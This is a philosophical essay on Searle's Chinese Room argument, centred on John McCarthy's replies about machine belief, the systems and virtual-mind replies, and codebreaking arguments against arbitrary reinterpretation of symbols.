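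McCarthy agreed with part of the second conclusion. In his *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he denied that a program that understands is a theory of understanding, and added that a useful theory must contain much more than the assertion that "the following program understands about restaurants". That description closely fits Schank's work, though McCarthy did not name him. But McCarthy's reason differed from Searle's. Searle thought the program could not explain understanding because it could run without producing any. McCarthy's objection would apply even to a program that understood restaurants perfectly, because one cannot tell from a working example which of its features matter.

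### The argument from premises

Searle later restated the argument so that it covered minds in general. He did this first in *Can Computers Think?*, a chapter of *Minds, Brains and Science* (1984), and again in 1990, when he called the premises axioms. Three of them lead to his main conclusion:

1. Computer programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.

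Searle therefore concludes that programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them. Syntax would be *constitutive* of semantics if having meaning were nothing more than having the right syntax.

The argument is valid as long as its terms keep the same meaning throughout. Suppose that running some program were enough by itself to give a system a mind. By the second premise, a mind has states with content, so running the program would also be enough for content. By the first premise, running a program is just manipulating symbols according to their form. Such manipulation would then be enough for content, which contradicts the third premise.

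The meaning is most likely to shift in the first premise. Searle meant that only formal properties matter to whether something is running a given program, which is why beer cans powered by windmills could in principle run the same program as a silicon chip. The premise would be false if it meant that a running computer has only formal properties, because the computer is also a physical object with a weight and a temperature. On Searle's reading, the argument shows that nothing has a mind *solely* because it runs a program, though a system that runs one might still have a mind because of something else about it.

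The thought experiment is meant to support the third premise. The man has all the syntax anyone could give him, but the symbols mean nothing to him. The Churchlands, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, described the room's purpose as "shoring up axiom 3".

Searle was less clear about whether the premise needed any support. In 1984 he called it a conceptual truth and said that the room reminds us of something we knew all along. In 1990 he first said that the room had "demonstrated" it, then said that at one level it was true by definition. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called it a "simple logical truth".

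The definitions of syntax and semantics establish only that the two are different, and one thing can guarantee a different thing. For example, having three equal sides is different from having three equal angles, but any triangle on a flat surface with equal sides also has equal angles. To show that syntax does not guarantee semantics, Searle needed either a further argument or a case of syntax without semantics. The room is meant to be such a case, so it matters a great deal whether he described it correctly. If his premise were true by definition, the room would only illustrate it, and objections to the room would not affect the argument.

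Searle's fourth premise is that brains cause minds. Together with his main conclusion, it implies that brains do not cause minds solely by running a program. He also inferred that anything else that causes minds must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He meant this as a trivial point. If a petrol engine drives his car at seventy-five miles an hour, he explained, a diesel engine that does the same must have at least the same power output, though it can work differently.

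### What Searle left open

Searle thought it obvious that some machines think, because he regarded the brain as a machine. He said that an artificial machine could think too, if it reproduced the relevant causes. In 1984 he imagined one that matched a human being molecule for molecule, and said that it would presumably be able to think.

Searle said that a digital computer could think if "digital computer" means anything we can describe as running a program, because people are digital computers in that sense too. He denied only that something could think solely because it ran the right program. He therefore thought that faster computers and larger programs would make no difference. In 1990 he applied the argument to networks of simple units working in parallel, reasoning that an ordinary computer can perform any computation they can, one step at a time.

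Searle also left open what a thinking machine might be made of. He imagined opening the heads of visiting Martians and finding only green slime, and said that the slime could produce minds if it had the right causal powers. In 1990 he wrote that, for all anyone knew, it might be possible to build a thinking machine from silicon chips or vacuum tubes. He called the question of whether only biological systems can think "up for grabs".

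Searle had been less careful in 1980, when he wrote that stones, toilet paper, wind and water pipes were the wrong kind of stuff to have intentionality. He mentioned toilet paper because Weizenbaum had shown how to make a computer from a roll of it and a pile of small stones. Most people would probably agree that toilet paper can't have intentionality, but the Chinese Room doesn't show this, because it is an argument about programs.

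In the *Monadology*, the German philosopher Gottfried Leibniz made an argument similar to Searle's. He imagined a thinking machine so large that someone could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing one another, but nothing to explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception does not belong to machines. Searle could not accept this conclusion because he thought brains were thinking machines, and a visitor to an equally large brain would also see only moving parts.

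"The Game", a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich, who wrote as A. Dneprov, comes closer to the Chinese Room. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium for four hours, doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that together they translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character concludes that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking. Each student could report only that he had not understood his own small part. Searle gave all the work to one man, who carries out every step and still does not know what the symbols mean.

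### From understanding to belief

Even if Searle was right about the room, he may not have refuted McCarthy. The man in the room does not understand Chinese, but McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat while denying that it understood the concept "too cold". Searle held that understanding requires mental states such as beliefs, but that leaves open whether a system that understands nothing can have beliefs. The man in the room does have beliefs, for instance that the rules tell him to write one squiggle after another.

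One could use concepts to connect understanding with belief, but this argument faces an objection. Believing that the customer did not eat the hamburger seems to require knowing what a hamburger is, and the man cannot tell from the Chinese text that it concerns hamburgers. But people can have beliefs about things they barely understand. A driver with only the vaguest idea of what a carburettor is can believe that hers is broken because a mechanic told her so. McCarthy went much further and ascribed a belief to a device that understands nothing, so he would not accept that a believer must understand the concepts in its belief.

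A stronger argument applies the thought experiment directly to belief rather than to understanding. SAM fits McCarthy's criteria for belief better than a thermostat does, because it draws consequences from what it has read, changes state as new sentences come in, and makes assertions. Suppose someone claims that running its program gives SAM the belief that the customer did not eat the hamburger. The man in the room can follow the same steps in Chinese and hand back the symbols for "No, he did not" without having any belief about a customer or a hamburger. If running the program were enough for the belief, he would have it.

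Searle's premises extend this result to every belief. A belief is about something, so it has content. If syntax is not sufficient for content, no program is sufficient for any belief, even one as simple as the belief that a room is too cold. Searle intended the argument to apply this broadly from the beginning. The abstract of his 1980 article states the conclusion in terms of intentionality and does not mention language. In 1990 he wrote, "What goes for Chinese goes for other forms of cognition as well."

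This is the best way to turn the Chinese Room against McCarthy, because it does not assume that a believer must understand a language. But it shows only that no machine has a belief solely because it runs a program, and McCarthy had not said that any machine does. His thermostat hardly had a program. His formal definition took account of the machine's world as well as the machine, and he expected some beliefs to come from observation. Even for the Chinese Room, he wrote in 1980 that the process the man carries out understands Chinese "provided certain other conditions for understanding are met", though he did not list them. So he could accept Searle's conclusion about programs and still ascribe beliefs to machines that are suitably connected to their surroundings. Searle denied that such connections would help. He was answering the robot reply, which holds that a computer with cameras and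 limbs could come to understand its symbols.

One can also adapt the thought experiment to a machine that has such connections but no program. Suppose a man sits in a closed box with a needle and a lever. His instructions are to push the lever up when the needle falls below one mark and down when it rises above another. Unknown to him, the needle shows the temperature of a room and the lever controls a furnace. He keeps the room as comfortable as a thermostat would, but he doesn't know there is a room, so he never believes it is too cold.

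This would not have troubled McCarthy, because he ascribed the belief to the thermostat and never to the metal strip inside it. He could say that the whole device, with a man in place of the strip, believes that the room is too cold, whatever the man believes. He could say the same about SAM's belief that the customer did not eat the hamburger. To refute McCarthy, Searle had to show that when the man lacks a belief, the system that contains him lacks it too.

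## Could the whole system understand when the man does not?

When Searle presented the Chinese Room at Berkeley, some listeners agreed that the man understands no Chinese but argued that he is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands the story about the hamburger. The system also includes a large ledger of rules, "data banks" of Chinese symbols, and pencils and scratch paper for the man's calculations. Searle called this argument the *systems reply*.

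The philosopher Georges Rey, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the man to a computer's central processor, the part that carries out instructions. Someone can claim that a computer understands Chinese without claiming that its processor does, since the same processor might be calculating a payroll a moment later.

### Taking the room away

Searle replied by imagining that the man memorises the ledger and the data banks, does all the calculations in his head, and works outdoors instead of in the room. The whole system is then inside him, yet he still understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that the system cannot understand it either, "because the system is just a part of him".

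Strong AI can't be defended by objecting that nobody could memorise the whole program. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, points out that on the view Searle is attacking, any physical system that runs the program must have the same mental states, so a slow man with an impossibly good memory counts as much as a computer does. Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, considers the memorised version decisive against the systems reply.

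Some defenders of the reply said that the man himself contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese, which have little to do with each other. Searle objected that the two are not even remotely alike, because the English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle".

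Robert Wilensky, a Berkeley computer scientist who wrote one of the 1980 commentaries, thought that Searle had described the wrong subsystem. The man knows about the order of the squiggles, but the Chinese subsystem need not know anything about symbols, just as people can understand a sentence without knowing what their neurons are doing. Wilensky imagined asking both whether they understand Chinese. The system, asked in Chinese, answers that of course it does, while the man, asked in English, says that he doesn't. Searle replied that there is still no understanding if the symbols have no meaning attached to them. He was right that the Chinese answer proves little, since any programmer can make a machine print it, but the man's answer is good evidence only about his own understanding.

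### Begging the question, and the stomach

Searle also argued that the systems reply begs the question. As far as he could see, the only reason to say that a subsystem understands Chinese was that its answers could fool native speakers. Fooling them would mean passing the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a machine has to pass for a human in a written conversation. But whether passing this test is enough for understanding was one of the points in dispute. Searle said his example showed two systems that both pass the test, only one of which understands.

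The example shows this only if the Chinese system does not understand, which the reply denies. Searle's charge is fair against people who, like the inventor Ray Kurzweil, say the system must understand because it answers so well. It does not apply to someone who says only that the man's ignorance leaves open whether the system understands.

Searle also used his stomach example against this reply. One could object that a stomach takes in food, not information. Searle answered that the Chinese symbols contain no information for the man either. He said that only the programmers and the people reading the symbols treat them as information, and that they could treat the food in a stomach the same way.

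But in the systems reply, understanding belongs to a system that runs the right program, not to everything that processes information. Nobody has found a program for conversation in the stomach, and there is no way to ask a stomach whether the customer in the story ate his hamburger. For the comparison to work, Searle would have to show that people could interpret digestion as a sensible conversation, and keep doing so as the meal went on. McCarthy argued from codebreaking that people cannot interpret symbols so freely once a text is long enough.

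### Dr Jekyll and Man2

McCarthy liked the memorised version because he thought the man would be doing what computers do all the time. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, he called the man Mr Hyde and the process the man carries out in his head Dr Jekyll, after the two personalities in Robert Louis Stevenson's story. Mr Hyde understands no Chinese, but McCarthy contended that Dr Jekyll could. He noted that Stevenson's characters seem to take turns using a body, whereas in Searle's example one *interprets* a program that specifies the other.

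An interpreter is a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Imagine a very simple one that can add one to the number in a box, take one away, check whether a box is empty, and stop or go to another line. Someone gives it these instructions:

1. If box B is empty, stop.
2. Take one from box B.
3. Add one to box A.
4. Go back to line 1.

If box A starts with 3 and box B with 2, the interpreter goes through the lines twice and stops with 5 in box A. The program can add any two whole numbers, although the interpreter has no instruction for adding two numbers. If the programmer had carelessly written line 3 twice, the answer would be 7. The program would then be bad at addition, but the interpreter would not have made a mistake, even though its memory holds everything that the program stores.

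McCarthy thought Searle had missed a difference of this kind. Searle had once summarised the Chinese Room argument in one sentence, and in *Notes for Chinese Room symposium* McCarthy claimed to refute it in one sentence too. He wrote that Searle "confuses the mental qualities of one computational process", such as Searle himself, with those of another process that the first might be interpreting.

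In his 1989 draft letter, McCarthy called the man's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process Man2. "Man2 knows Chinese and Man1 doesn't," he wrote. He suggested that this sounds odd only because people do not ordinarily carry out several independent mental processes. If they did, he added, we might not be able to say that Searle wrote his article. We might have to say instead that Searle3 wrote it, and that Searle1 and Searle2 disagreed with it and nearly stopped him from making the Searle body mail it.

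The interpreter shows that two processes can differ even when one carries out the other, but being good at addition is not a mental quality. McCarthy still needed a reason to think that a process like Man2 could know or believe anything. He offered one in his example of the scientist who explains a system's behaviour by matching its inner states with beliefs and goals. That scientist ascribes to the system a knowledge of the world distinct from Man1's. Good answers alone don't justify this, because the scientist also has to find the beliefs in the memory.

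McCarthy's 1979 criteria for belief also give some support to distinguishing Man1 from Man2, although he didn't apply them to this case. They require that a machine's beliefs be as consistent as possible and that it believe what it asserts unless it has a reason to lie. If the man loves red but the rules lead him to write in Chinese that he likes blue best, a single set of beliefs would make him either inconsistent or a liar. If Man1 and Man2 have separate sets of beliefs, each is consistent and sincere.

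This shows that ascribing two sets of beliefs is tidier than ascribing one. Searle would answer that ascribing beliefs only to Man1 is tidier still, and that the Chinese answers are marks on paper that mean nothing to anyone in the head. McCarthy could reply that this does not explain the content of the answers, since nothing Man1 believes about colours accounts for the choice of blue. Searle would then point to the programmers, whose beliefs shaped the rules.

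### A mind that the system produces

McCarthy said that he favoured the systems reply, which holds that the whole system understands Chinese. But Man2 is not quite the whole system, because he is the personality of a process that the system carries out. This makes McCarthy's answer close to what the Stanford Encyclopedia calls the *virtual mind reply*, which holds that running the program may produce a new mind that understands Chinese and is neither the man nor the system that contains him.

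For example, one machine can run a video game with a clever character who speaks only Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English. The machine can't be both, so it seems wrong to identify it with either.

Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind in his 1980 commentary. He thought ordinary minds have many parts that interpret, and misinterpret, one another's activity. If a mind were split so that one part merely did the housekeeping for the other, he would expect each to have its own experience, perhaps on a different time scale. He agreed with Searle that the host, the part doing the housekeeping, would not understand Chinese very well. Searle answered that even if some parts of a mind process symbols without content, other parts must attach meaning to them for there to be any understanding.

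The philosopher David Cole developed the reply by imagining more of the conversation. Schank's programs answered questions about customers in restaurants, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions about itself. People might ask it in Chinese how tall it is, where it lives, what it had for breakfast or what it thinks of Mao. The answers would not be the man's. He may have had toast but hand back symbols that mean rice porridge. His memories and opinions don't influence the answers, though his willingness to work hard does. Cole concluded that if running the program creates any understanding, the man is not the one who understands.

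Cole also imagined a program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean. The Chinese answers express one set of memories and beliefs and the Korean answers another, and each speaker denies knowing the other's language. There would seem to be two minds, but they could not both be identical to the one system that runs them, because only one of them knows Korean. Cole inferred that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that produce them.

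Cole's first conclusion is conditional, which matters because a novelist can write letters from a Chinese widow and a Korean sailor, with different memories and opinions, without creating two more minds. The letters are evidence of the novelist's own mind, and Searle could treat the Chinese and Korean answers as evidence of the programmers' minds. The cases differ because a novelist has to think of each reply, while the programmers may never have thought of the question. But that shows only that the program helps produce the answers, not that it does so by understanding.

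The philosopher John Haugeland used the distinction between a mind and whatever carries it out to criticise Searle's method. Searle had set out to imagine his own mind working as all minds do according to the theory. Haugeland pointed out that Searle instead imagines himself consciously carrying out the steps that are supposed to produce another mind. The theory does not imply that the person carrying out those steps will understand Chinese, so his failure to understand it doesn't count against the theory.

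The physicist Roger Penrose finds it implausible that a person carrying out a procedure could bring about a disembodied understanding that had no effect on the person's own consciousness. Harnad thinks the only reason to posit such a second mind is a wish to save the theory. Memorising and manipulating a great many meaningless symbols seems unlikely to give someone a second personality. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block both compared the case in which the man memorises the rules to multiple personality, but people with that diagnosis did not develop the condition by learning rules.

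### From the man to his parts

In the version where the man memorises the rules, Searle argues that the system does not understand Chinese because it is part of the man, who does not understand it. This reasoning is unreliable in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, such as a brain's weight of 1.4 kg.

The philosopher Jack Copeland makes the criticism with an example closer to thinking. He says that modules in our brains solve tensor equations when we catch cricket balls, although most of us could not solve them on paper. In the same way, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese even though Searle does not.

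Searle can answer both examples. A part doesn't weigh the same as the whole, but some things a part does count as things the whole does. If a man's stomach digests a pizza, the man digests it. Searle made this comparison when Dennett claimed that he, not his brain, understood English. If understanding is like digestion, the man would understand Chinese if any part of him did. The cricket ball follows a curve through the air without solving any equations, and Searle could say that the brain likewise only behaves as if it solved them.

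But the comparison with digestion assumes that whatever goes on in the man's head belongs to him, as his digestion does, and McCarthy disputes this. When the great fish in the Bible swallowed the prophet Jonah, everything in Jonah was also in the fish. Jonah presumably understood Hebrew, but the fish did not. Searle would reply that Jonah was never part of the fish and had his own brain, whereas Man2 has to share the brain of Man1. That difference is real, but the example still shows that Searle cannot rely only on the fact that everything in the system is in the man. He also has to show that one brain cannot support two sets of beliefs, or that a process made of rule-following cannot have any beliefs.

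Dennett raised a similar complaint about the original room, where the man is a part of the system. In their 1982 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he accused Searle of arguing that since no part of the system understands, the whole system doesn't either. He thought this was the reverse of the mistake of looking for the part of a person that enjoys pizza, when only the whole person can enjoy it.

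Searle denied arguing this way. He accepted that a whole can have properties its parts lack. He objected instead that neither the man nor the larger system "has any way of attaching any meanings to the Chinese symbols". He held that both have syntax but no semantics, and that no defender of the systems reply had begun to explain how the larger system could get from syntax to semantics.

This argument is better because it does not depend on parts and wholes. But Searle had to explain how he knew that the system could not attach meanings to the symbols. He asked us to imagine that the man has memorised everything. The man still does not understand, and the system contains nothing that isn't in him. This brings back the inference from the man to his parts. Searle could instead rely directly on his premise that syntax is not sufficient for semantics. But then the Chinese Room would no longer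 support that premise, because he would need the premise to defend his description of the room.

### What the rule book would contain

Dennett also suspected that Searle's story was persuasive because it made the system look small. Searle found it hard to imagine that anyone "not in the grip of an ideology" could think a person together with "bits of paper" might understand Chinese. Dennett observed that a person with bits of paper does not sound very different from a person alone, and suggested thinking instead of a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

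Searle replied that he had always assumed there would be a very large number of bits of paper. He thought the number made no difference, because paper adds nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett thought this missed the point, since nobody was claiming that the paper added to the man's powers.

In his 1990 notes, McCarthy considered what would be written on the paper. He had already excluded rules that merely rearrange the words of a question or let the man translate into English. He added that the man must not use codebreaking to work out what the questions or the stored facts mean. Otherwise the man might learn Chinese, and the good answers would depend on his own understanding. McCarthy did not guarantee that these were the only ways to cheat.

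His exclusions make the example fairer to both sides. We could learn nothing about better programs from one that used keyword tricks, and nobody could credit the process with answers that came from the man's own knowledge.

McCarthy recommended distinguishing the system's store of facts from the algorithms that use them. In principle, a programmer could build every fact into the algorithms. But McCarthy thought the distinction was practically essential for studying intelligence in people or machines, and noted that people communicate mainly in facts even when explaining a procedure.

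Suppose the store contains a Chinese sentence saying that a restaurant closes on Mondays. The process could use it to explain why a customer in a story found the door locked, or to advise someone not to go on Monday. If a visitor wrote in Chinese that the restaurant now opens every day, the process could replace the sentence, and its later answers would change. The man would notice only that he had replaced one row of marks with another. On McCarthy's criteria, the process would have changed its belief about the restaurant, even though the man never had a belief about it.

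The program would have to do more than look things up. McCarthy wrote in his 1989 drafts that it would have to "observe" its own "mental" state and produce sentences about it, for instance when asked whether it remembered an earlier remark. In a version of the letter dated 2 January 1990, he accepted that nobody could yet build such a program. He thought philosophers should wait until somebody had built one before arguing whether it "really knows" what people had put into it.

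None of this proves that the process would understand anything. If one row of marks means nothing to the system, it is not obvious why a library of them should mean more, and Harnad rejects appeals to sheer complexity for this reason. But the size of the program does affect how much we can learn from the man. Suppose that one answer takes a billion steps, and that he performs one step every second without sleeping. He will need almost 32 years. Each hour he will carry out 3,600 steps, all much alike. He would be poorly placed to judge whether the conversation made sense, and there is no obvious reason to expect him to judge any better whether anything understood it.

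### What the reply establishes

Wilensky pointed out that defenders of the systems reply need only claim that, if something other than an ordinary person can understand a language, the man's failure to understand Chinese does not show that the system fails to understand it. They need not claim that any program understands. Someone who assumes from the start that only ordinary people can understand a language does not need the Chinese Room, because a program is obviously not an ordinary person.

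I think the reply succeeds in this modest form. Strong AI claims that running the right program is sufficient for understanding, so a counterexample must be a case in which the program runs and nothing understands. Searle shows only that the man doesn't understand. Harnad, who defends Searle's argument, grants that it is not a proof and calls it the only plausible prediction based on what we know.

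Harnad's prediction also depends on his view that understanding a language means understanding it consciously. He allows that someone may know a telephone number unconsciously and discover this when their fingers dial it. But he thinks that it makes sense to speak of unconscious mental states only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that nobody could correspond with a pen-pal unconsciously for a lifetime and count as understanding the letters. This is plausible about understanding but less clearly true of belief, which McCarthy was willing to ascribe to machines without any consciousness. If McCarthy was right, Man2 could believe that the customer did not eat the hamburger even if Man2 was not conscious.

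McCarthy had not shown that Man2 has this belief. The comparison with an interpreter explains how Man2 could know Chinese when Man1 does not, but an interpreter can also run a program that knows nothing. In 1980 McCarthy had said that Dr Jekyll would understand Chinese only if other conditions were met. His later claim that Man2 knows Chinese omits these conditions and assumes that a process that handles symbols by their shapes can meet them.

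## Can the structure of symbols fix what they mean?

Searle thought that handling symbols according to their shapes could not produce an understanding of Chinese, because syntax is not sufficient for semantics. In *Scientific American*, the Churchlands accused him of begging the question with this premise. Searle admitted that he had not spent much time arguing for it. He took it to be a logical truth and said that anyone who tried to imagine the opposite would run into inconsistencies.

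To show this, he supposed that some undetectable Chinese thinking was going on in the room. Something would then have to give the shuffled symbols their Chinese meanings, perhaps the fact that Chinese speakers wrote the program. But the man might get bored and treat the symbols as chess moves, and a woman looking through the window might take them for stock-market predictions. Searle asked which semantics the system would then have. He concluded that there is no limit to how people can interpret the symbols, which "have no intrinsic semantics".

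McCarthy had until then considered Searle's axioms too vague for detailed comment, but he thought this passage committed Searle to a testable but false claim. He gave his reasons in the letter to *Scientific American* that he began on 25 December 1989. The letter survives in archived drafts, the latest dated 10 January 1990, and the magazine probably never printed it. On 3 April, McCarthy (1990) told Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, that he suspected he would have heard by then if the magazine planned to print it.

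### Running out of knights

Suppose someone reads a Chinese sentence about a dog as a prediction about IBM, taking the character for "dog" to mean "IBM". McCarthy (1990) pointed out that this person must also find new meanings for the other characters so that the whole sentence makes sense. He may succeed with one sentence. But when the character for "dog" appears again, it must still mean "IBM", and some of the characters around it already have new meanings from the first sentence, so the new interpretation very soon breaks down. In the draft of 2 January, McCarthy conceded that one can always reinterpret a word that occurs only once, but he thought such tricks would not be enough to give the whole text a chosen meaning.

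Interpreting a Chinese conversation as a chess game is no easier. If the Chinese for "yes" means "bishop takes knight", a speaker who says yes three times has taken three knights, one more than his opponent started with.

McCarthy challenged anyone to turn a full page of conversation from a Chinese novel into a stock-market prediction by assigning new meanings to the written characters. He expected the attempt to fail in the same way as an attempt to solve a cryptogram that starts with a few wrong guesses.

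In the draft of 3 January, McCarthy also explained why rival readings of a language should be hard to sustain. He argued that a useful language needs redundancy. Fragments of a text must usually mean something by themselves, or nobody could follow a sentence while hearing it. When speakers return to a topic, they use similar words in new relations to the words around them, and these changing relations rule out arbitrary readings. He thought the same would hold for the languages computers use internally for reasoning.

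### How long must a cryptogram be?

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet stands for another letter throughout the message. The key is the list of replacements. There are 26 choices for the first letter, 25 for the second and so on, so there are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Picking out one key takes the base-2 logarithm of this number, about 88.4 bits of information, or roughly the answers to 88 yes-or-no questions.

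A string of random letters carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits per letter. English carries much less, because a reader can often guess what comes next, as with the *u* after a *q*. McCarthy put the figure at about one bit per letter. The remaining 3.7 bits are redundancy, and they are what the codebreaker uses. Each extra letter of the message cuts the number of wrong keys that still produce readable English by a factor of 2³·⁷, or 13. The wrong keys run out when the redundancy of the message equals the information in the key:

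n = 88.4 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 24 letters

Claude Shannon, who founded the mathematical theory of communication, called this length the *unicity distance*. The same assumptions also give the expected number of wrong keys for messages of different lengths.

| Length of message | Wrong keys that still give readable English |
|---|---|
| 10 letters | About 3,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 20 letters | About 21,000 |
| 24 letters | Fewer than 1 |
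| 30 letters | 1 chance in 6 million |
| 40 letters | 1 chance in 900 million billion |

McCarthy said that solutions are generally unique beyond about 20 letters. The exact figure depends on how one measures the redundancy of English. Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, uses 3.2 bits per letter and gets 27.6 letters. The course notes *Information Theory* (2005) use only 2.7 bits, but take into account that a 30-letter message contains on average only 14 different letters. The codebreaker needs only the part of the key for those letters, which is 59.5 bits, so the estimate falls to about 22 letters. According to the textbook *Cryptography*, such estimates may be inaccurate for short texts. These differences hardly matter to McCarthy's argument, because any real conversation is far longer.

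He guessed that Chinese would need at most a few hundred characters, without giving a calculation. For a vocabulary of 3,000 characters, the full key contains about 30,000 bits, and a text of a few hundred characters could not determine all of it. But the codebreaker again needs to identify only the characters that occur in the text, so the guess may still be right.

### A dictionary as long as the text

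McCarthy argued that the rules for the stock-market reading would almost certainly be as long as the text, not that the reading was impossible. He based this on the theory of algorithmic complexity, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest program that can produce it.

The cryptogram WNAIW, for example, can be decoded as either RIVER or WATER if each letter may have its own shift along the alphabet. The sender could have moved the letters of RIVER forward by 5, 5, 5, 4 and 5 places, or those of WATER by 0, 13, 7, 4 and 5. With a free choice of shift for every letter, the message can stand for any five-letter word, but the word then depends on the shifts as much as on the message.

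Reading the Chinese conversation as a prediction would similarly require rules such as "the first time this character occurs it means IBM, and the second time it means *fall*". The rules would have to grow as the conversation went on. McCarthy observed that nobody could learn such a language, least of all a two-year-old. The ordinary Chinese dictionary stays the same length and works for the next sentence too. McCarthy had already remarked in his notes of August 1986 that codebreakers can tell a solution is right because it decodes additional material.

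So Searle was right that one can assign the symbols any number of interpretations. But he used this to suggest that the Chinese reading is no better justified than the others, and McCarthy gave a good reason to think that it is. The man who is bored with his symbols can announce that they are chess moves, but he can't use them to play chess.

### What the codebreaker already knows

The calculation depends on things that are not in the message, so McCarthy claimed too much when he suggested that it was a counterexample to Searle's premise. The figure of 3.7 bits is a fact about English, and a codebreaker who knows no English can't use it. She can reject a key that produces "xqzt" only because she knows which strings are words, and she can reject "the dog fell four points by noon" only because she knows about dogs. The unicity distance is the length at which a text has only one solution for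 someone who can already check it against knowledge of a language and the world.

McCarthy's ban on codebreaking in the Chinese Room reflects this, because it keeps the man from using what he already knows. In the drafts McCarthy guessed that a linguist with a whole Chinese novel and nothing else could work out most of the words in a year or two. But any linguist would also use what she already knows about novels, such as that the people in them eat, quarrel and have names.

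The decipherment of Linear B, a script from Bronze Age Greece, gives some support to both sides. Alice Kober and Michael Ventris found patterns of word endings in the signs before anyone knew what language they recorded. Ventris then tried reading some words as the names of towns in Crete, and Greek words began to appear. The scholars learned a lot from the structure of the signs, but the meanings came from places and words already known.

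In the draft of 10 January, McCarthy considered a child whose mother points at the cat and says "kitty". The child might take the word to mean *finger*, but this becomes less plausible when the mother points at the dog and says "doggie". The child's evidence includes gestures and animals as well as words, but pointing still can't rule out every other meaning. The American philosopher W. V. Quine had asked in 1960 how a linguist could tell whether an unfamiliar word meant *rabbit* or *undetached part of a rabbit*, since one is present whenever the other is. Children probably ignore such alternatives because they come to the lesson already expecting words to stand for whole animals.

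McCarthy predicted that the symbols inside a computer would be as redundant as English, but engineers often compress data by removing redundancy. If they removed all of it, decoding the data with any key would produce something readable, and the text would have many possible readings, however long it was. Someone would need the decompression program to make sense of the data.

Computer programs have meanings in one well-defined sense. In *Turing, Searle, and Thought*, a commentary on the 1990 article, Bourbaki objected that every programming language has written semantic rules that determine what each program does. McCarthy had likewise insisted in 1986 that nobody can interpret a program arbitrarily if a machine is to run it. An instruction that makes the machine add one to a stored number can't mean "subtract one". But these rules connect symbols with operations of the machine, so they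 leave open whether the stored number counts hamburgers or passengers.

Searle later denied that machines have even syntax of their own. As a reviewer in The New York Review of Books summarised his view, computers manipulate symbols only in the sense that people built them so that people could interpret their operations that way. McCarthy's argument has some force here too, because very few physical objects go through steps that anyone could interpret as a long calculation without making up the rules along the way.

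Even if symbols have only one possible reading, that reading may still be only a reader's interpretation. A page of a Chinese novel has essentially one sensible reading, but the page understands nothing. Searle would say that the page has derived intentionality, and so would most of his opponents. His premise combines two claims. The first is that the form of symbols does not determine their meaning, and the second is that a system which has only the form does not grasp the meaning. McCarthy's argument damages the first claim, at least as Searle illustrated it. The second survives, because solving a cryptogram shows us what the message means but not whether the paper it is written on understands it.

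### Every word reshuffled at once

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Hilary Putnam argued that one kind of rival reading remains possible however long the text becomes. Such a reading simultaneously changes what all the words refer to.

An imaginary restaurant contains only a customer, a waitress and a hamburger. The customer is angry and the hamburger is burnt. Suppose the customer's counterpart is the waitress, the waitress's counterpart is the hamburger, and the hamburger's counterpart is the customer. We can then reinterpret the language so that every name refers to the counterpart of its old referent, and every description applies to the counterparts of the things it used to apply to.

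"The hamburger is burnt" is now about the customer, and it is still true because "burnt" now applies to the customer, the counterpart of the burnt hamburger. "The customer is angry" is now a true sentence about the waitress. "The waitress is burnt" was false and remains false, because it is now about the hamburger and "burnt" applies only to the customer.

The general proof starts with any rule π that pairs each thing with a counterpart, so that everything is the counterpart of exactly one thing. The sentence F(*a*) is true if *a* is among the things that are F. On the new reading, it is true if π(*a*) is among the counterparts of those things, which happens in the same cases. Relations such as "ordered" work the same way, and "all" and "some" cover the same things on both readings. Every sentence therefore keeps its truth value, so adding more sentences never reveals the change.

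McCarthy could object that the rule π will usually be a long, arbitrary list, so its length rules it out. This excludes most reshufflings, but a rule that swaps every place with its mirror image takes only one line to state. If "left" then applies to what we call the right, and "right" to what we call the left, a long and detailed text about people, hearts and writing hands will fit as well as before. A reader who looked at some actual people would discover that most of them write with the other hand, but that evidence comes from outside the text.

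David Lewis answered Putnam by proposing that some properties are more natural than others and so better candidates for what a word means. Being a dog is a natural property, whereas being the counterpart of a dog is not. On this view, the world helps determine which interpretation is correct. Other philosophers appeal to causes, so that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers because of our dealings with them. Putnam replied that a theory of natural properties or causes is also made of words, which can be reinterpreted like any others. His critics thought this missed the point, because they claimed that causes fix reference, not that the word "cause" does.

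Putnam was arguing against a view of truth, not against thinking machines, and his argument applies to English sentences as much as to Chinese ones in a computer. It would also apply to human beliefs if their content came only from their relations to each other. Anyone who uses it to deny content to machines must therefore explain why it doesn't apply to people. Searle's answer was that people have intrinsic intentionality, but he could not say how the brain produces it.

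### Meaning as a role in reasoning

Some philosophers think Searle and Putnam both start from the wrong idea of meaning. Gilbert Harman and Ned Block developed a theory called *conceptual role semantics*, in which a symbol's meaning is its role in thought. That role includes the evidence that leads someone to accept sentences containing the symbol and the conclusions they draw from those sentences.

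The theory works best for logical words. Suppose a system has a symbol, #, and goes from "A" and "B" to "A # B", and from "A # B" to "A" and to "B". Then # means *and*. It is hard to see what else the system would need in order to mean this, and observing the world would not supply it. If this is right, Searle's premise has at least one exception.

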